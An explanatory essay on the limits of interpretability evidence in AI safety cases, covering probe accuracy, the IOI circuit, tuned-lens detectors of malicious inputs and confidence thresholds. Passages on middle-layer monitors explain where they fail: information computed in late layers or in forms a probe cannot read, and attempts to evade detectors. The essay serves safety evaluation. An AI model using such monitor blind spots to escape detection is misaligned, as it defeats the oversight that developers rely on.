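A safety argument, or safety case, gives reasons and evidence for believing that an AI system won't cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. A developer might train a probe on a middle layer to recognize harmful requests, find that it is very accurate, and argue that the model will refuse such requests because it can tell that they are harmful. The probe's accuracy is evidence that the layer contains information about whether a request is harmful, at least for requests like the ones tested, but it isn't by itself evidence that the model will refuse.

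Supporting the developer's conclusion would require changing what the probe reads and showing that refusals change accordingly. Even that wouldn't be enough to estimate how often the model will refuse, because later components may partly counteract the refusal. The IOI numbers illustrate how large the error could be. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and everything except one late head makes refusal 245 times as likely as compliance. An estimate that omits this head would put the failure rate at about 4 in 1,000. If the head reduces the ratio to 35, as L10H7 does in IOI, the true rate is about 28 in 1,000.

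Middle-layer probes are much better suited to monitoring. A monitor only has to detect dangerous cases, and it can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the monitor relies on. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the sequence of predictions across layers can identify malicious inputs with high accuracy. A developer could rely on such a detector without explaining how the model uses those predictions, provided it also works on new inputs and on attempts to evade it.

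A probe that monitors a middle layer for dangerous behaviour gives weaker evidence when it raises no alarm than when it raises one. The relevant information may be present in a form the probe can't read, or the model may compute it only in a later layer. For some tokens, especially the results of calculations, the prediction still changes substantially in the last 15 percent of layers. The developer would need to test probes at several depths, including near the end, on examples where the dangerous behaviour occurs.

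Removing a circuit that was important for a dangerous behaviour in the original model doesn't show that the modified model has lost the ability. In the IOI results, removing the three heads that do most of the copying left 95 percent of the logit difference intact. The developer therefore has to test the modified model directly, using varied prompts and serious attempts to bring out the behaviour.

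Arguments based on a model's confidence need evidence from the end of the network. Suppose a system hands a decision to a person whenever the model gives its preferred action a probability below 90 percent. A middle-layer circuit might identify the action correctly, but negative heads, suppression neurons and the normalization scale can move the probability across the threshold. The developer would have to check whether the final probabilities are well calibrated on the kinds of decisions the system will face.

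These methods also mostly explain the choice of a single token, while a safety argument usually concerns a whole answer or a long series of actions. When a late component changes which token the model produces, that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so a small error in explaining one prediction can matter more over a long answer. Nobody has traced a behaviour of that length through a frontier model in as much detail as IOI, so safety arguments have to rely mostly on tests of the complete system.

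A partial circuit can still suggest what to test. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 Small finds the right name by detecting which one appears twice, repeating the other name should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of an IOI example. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes them.
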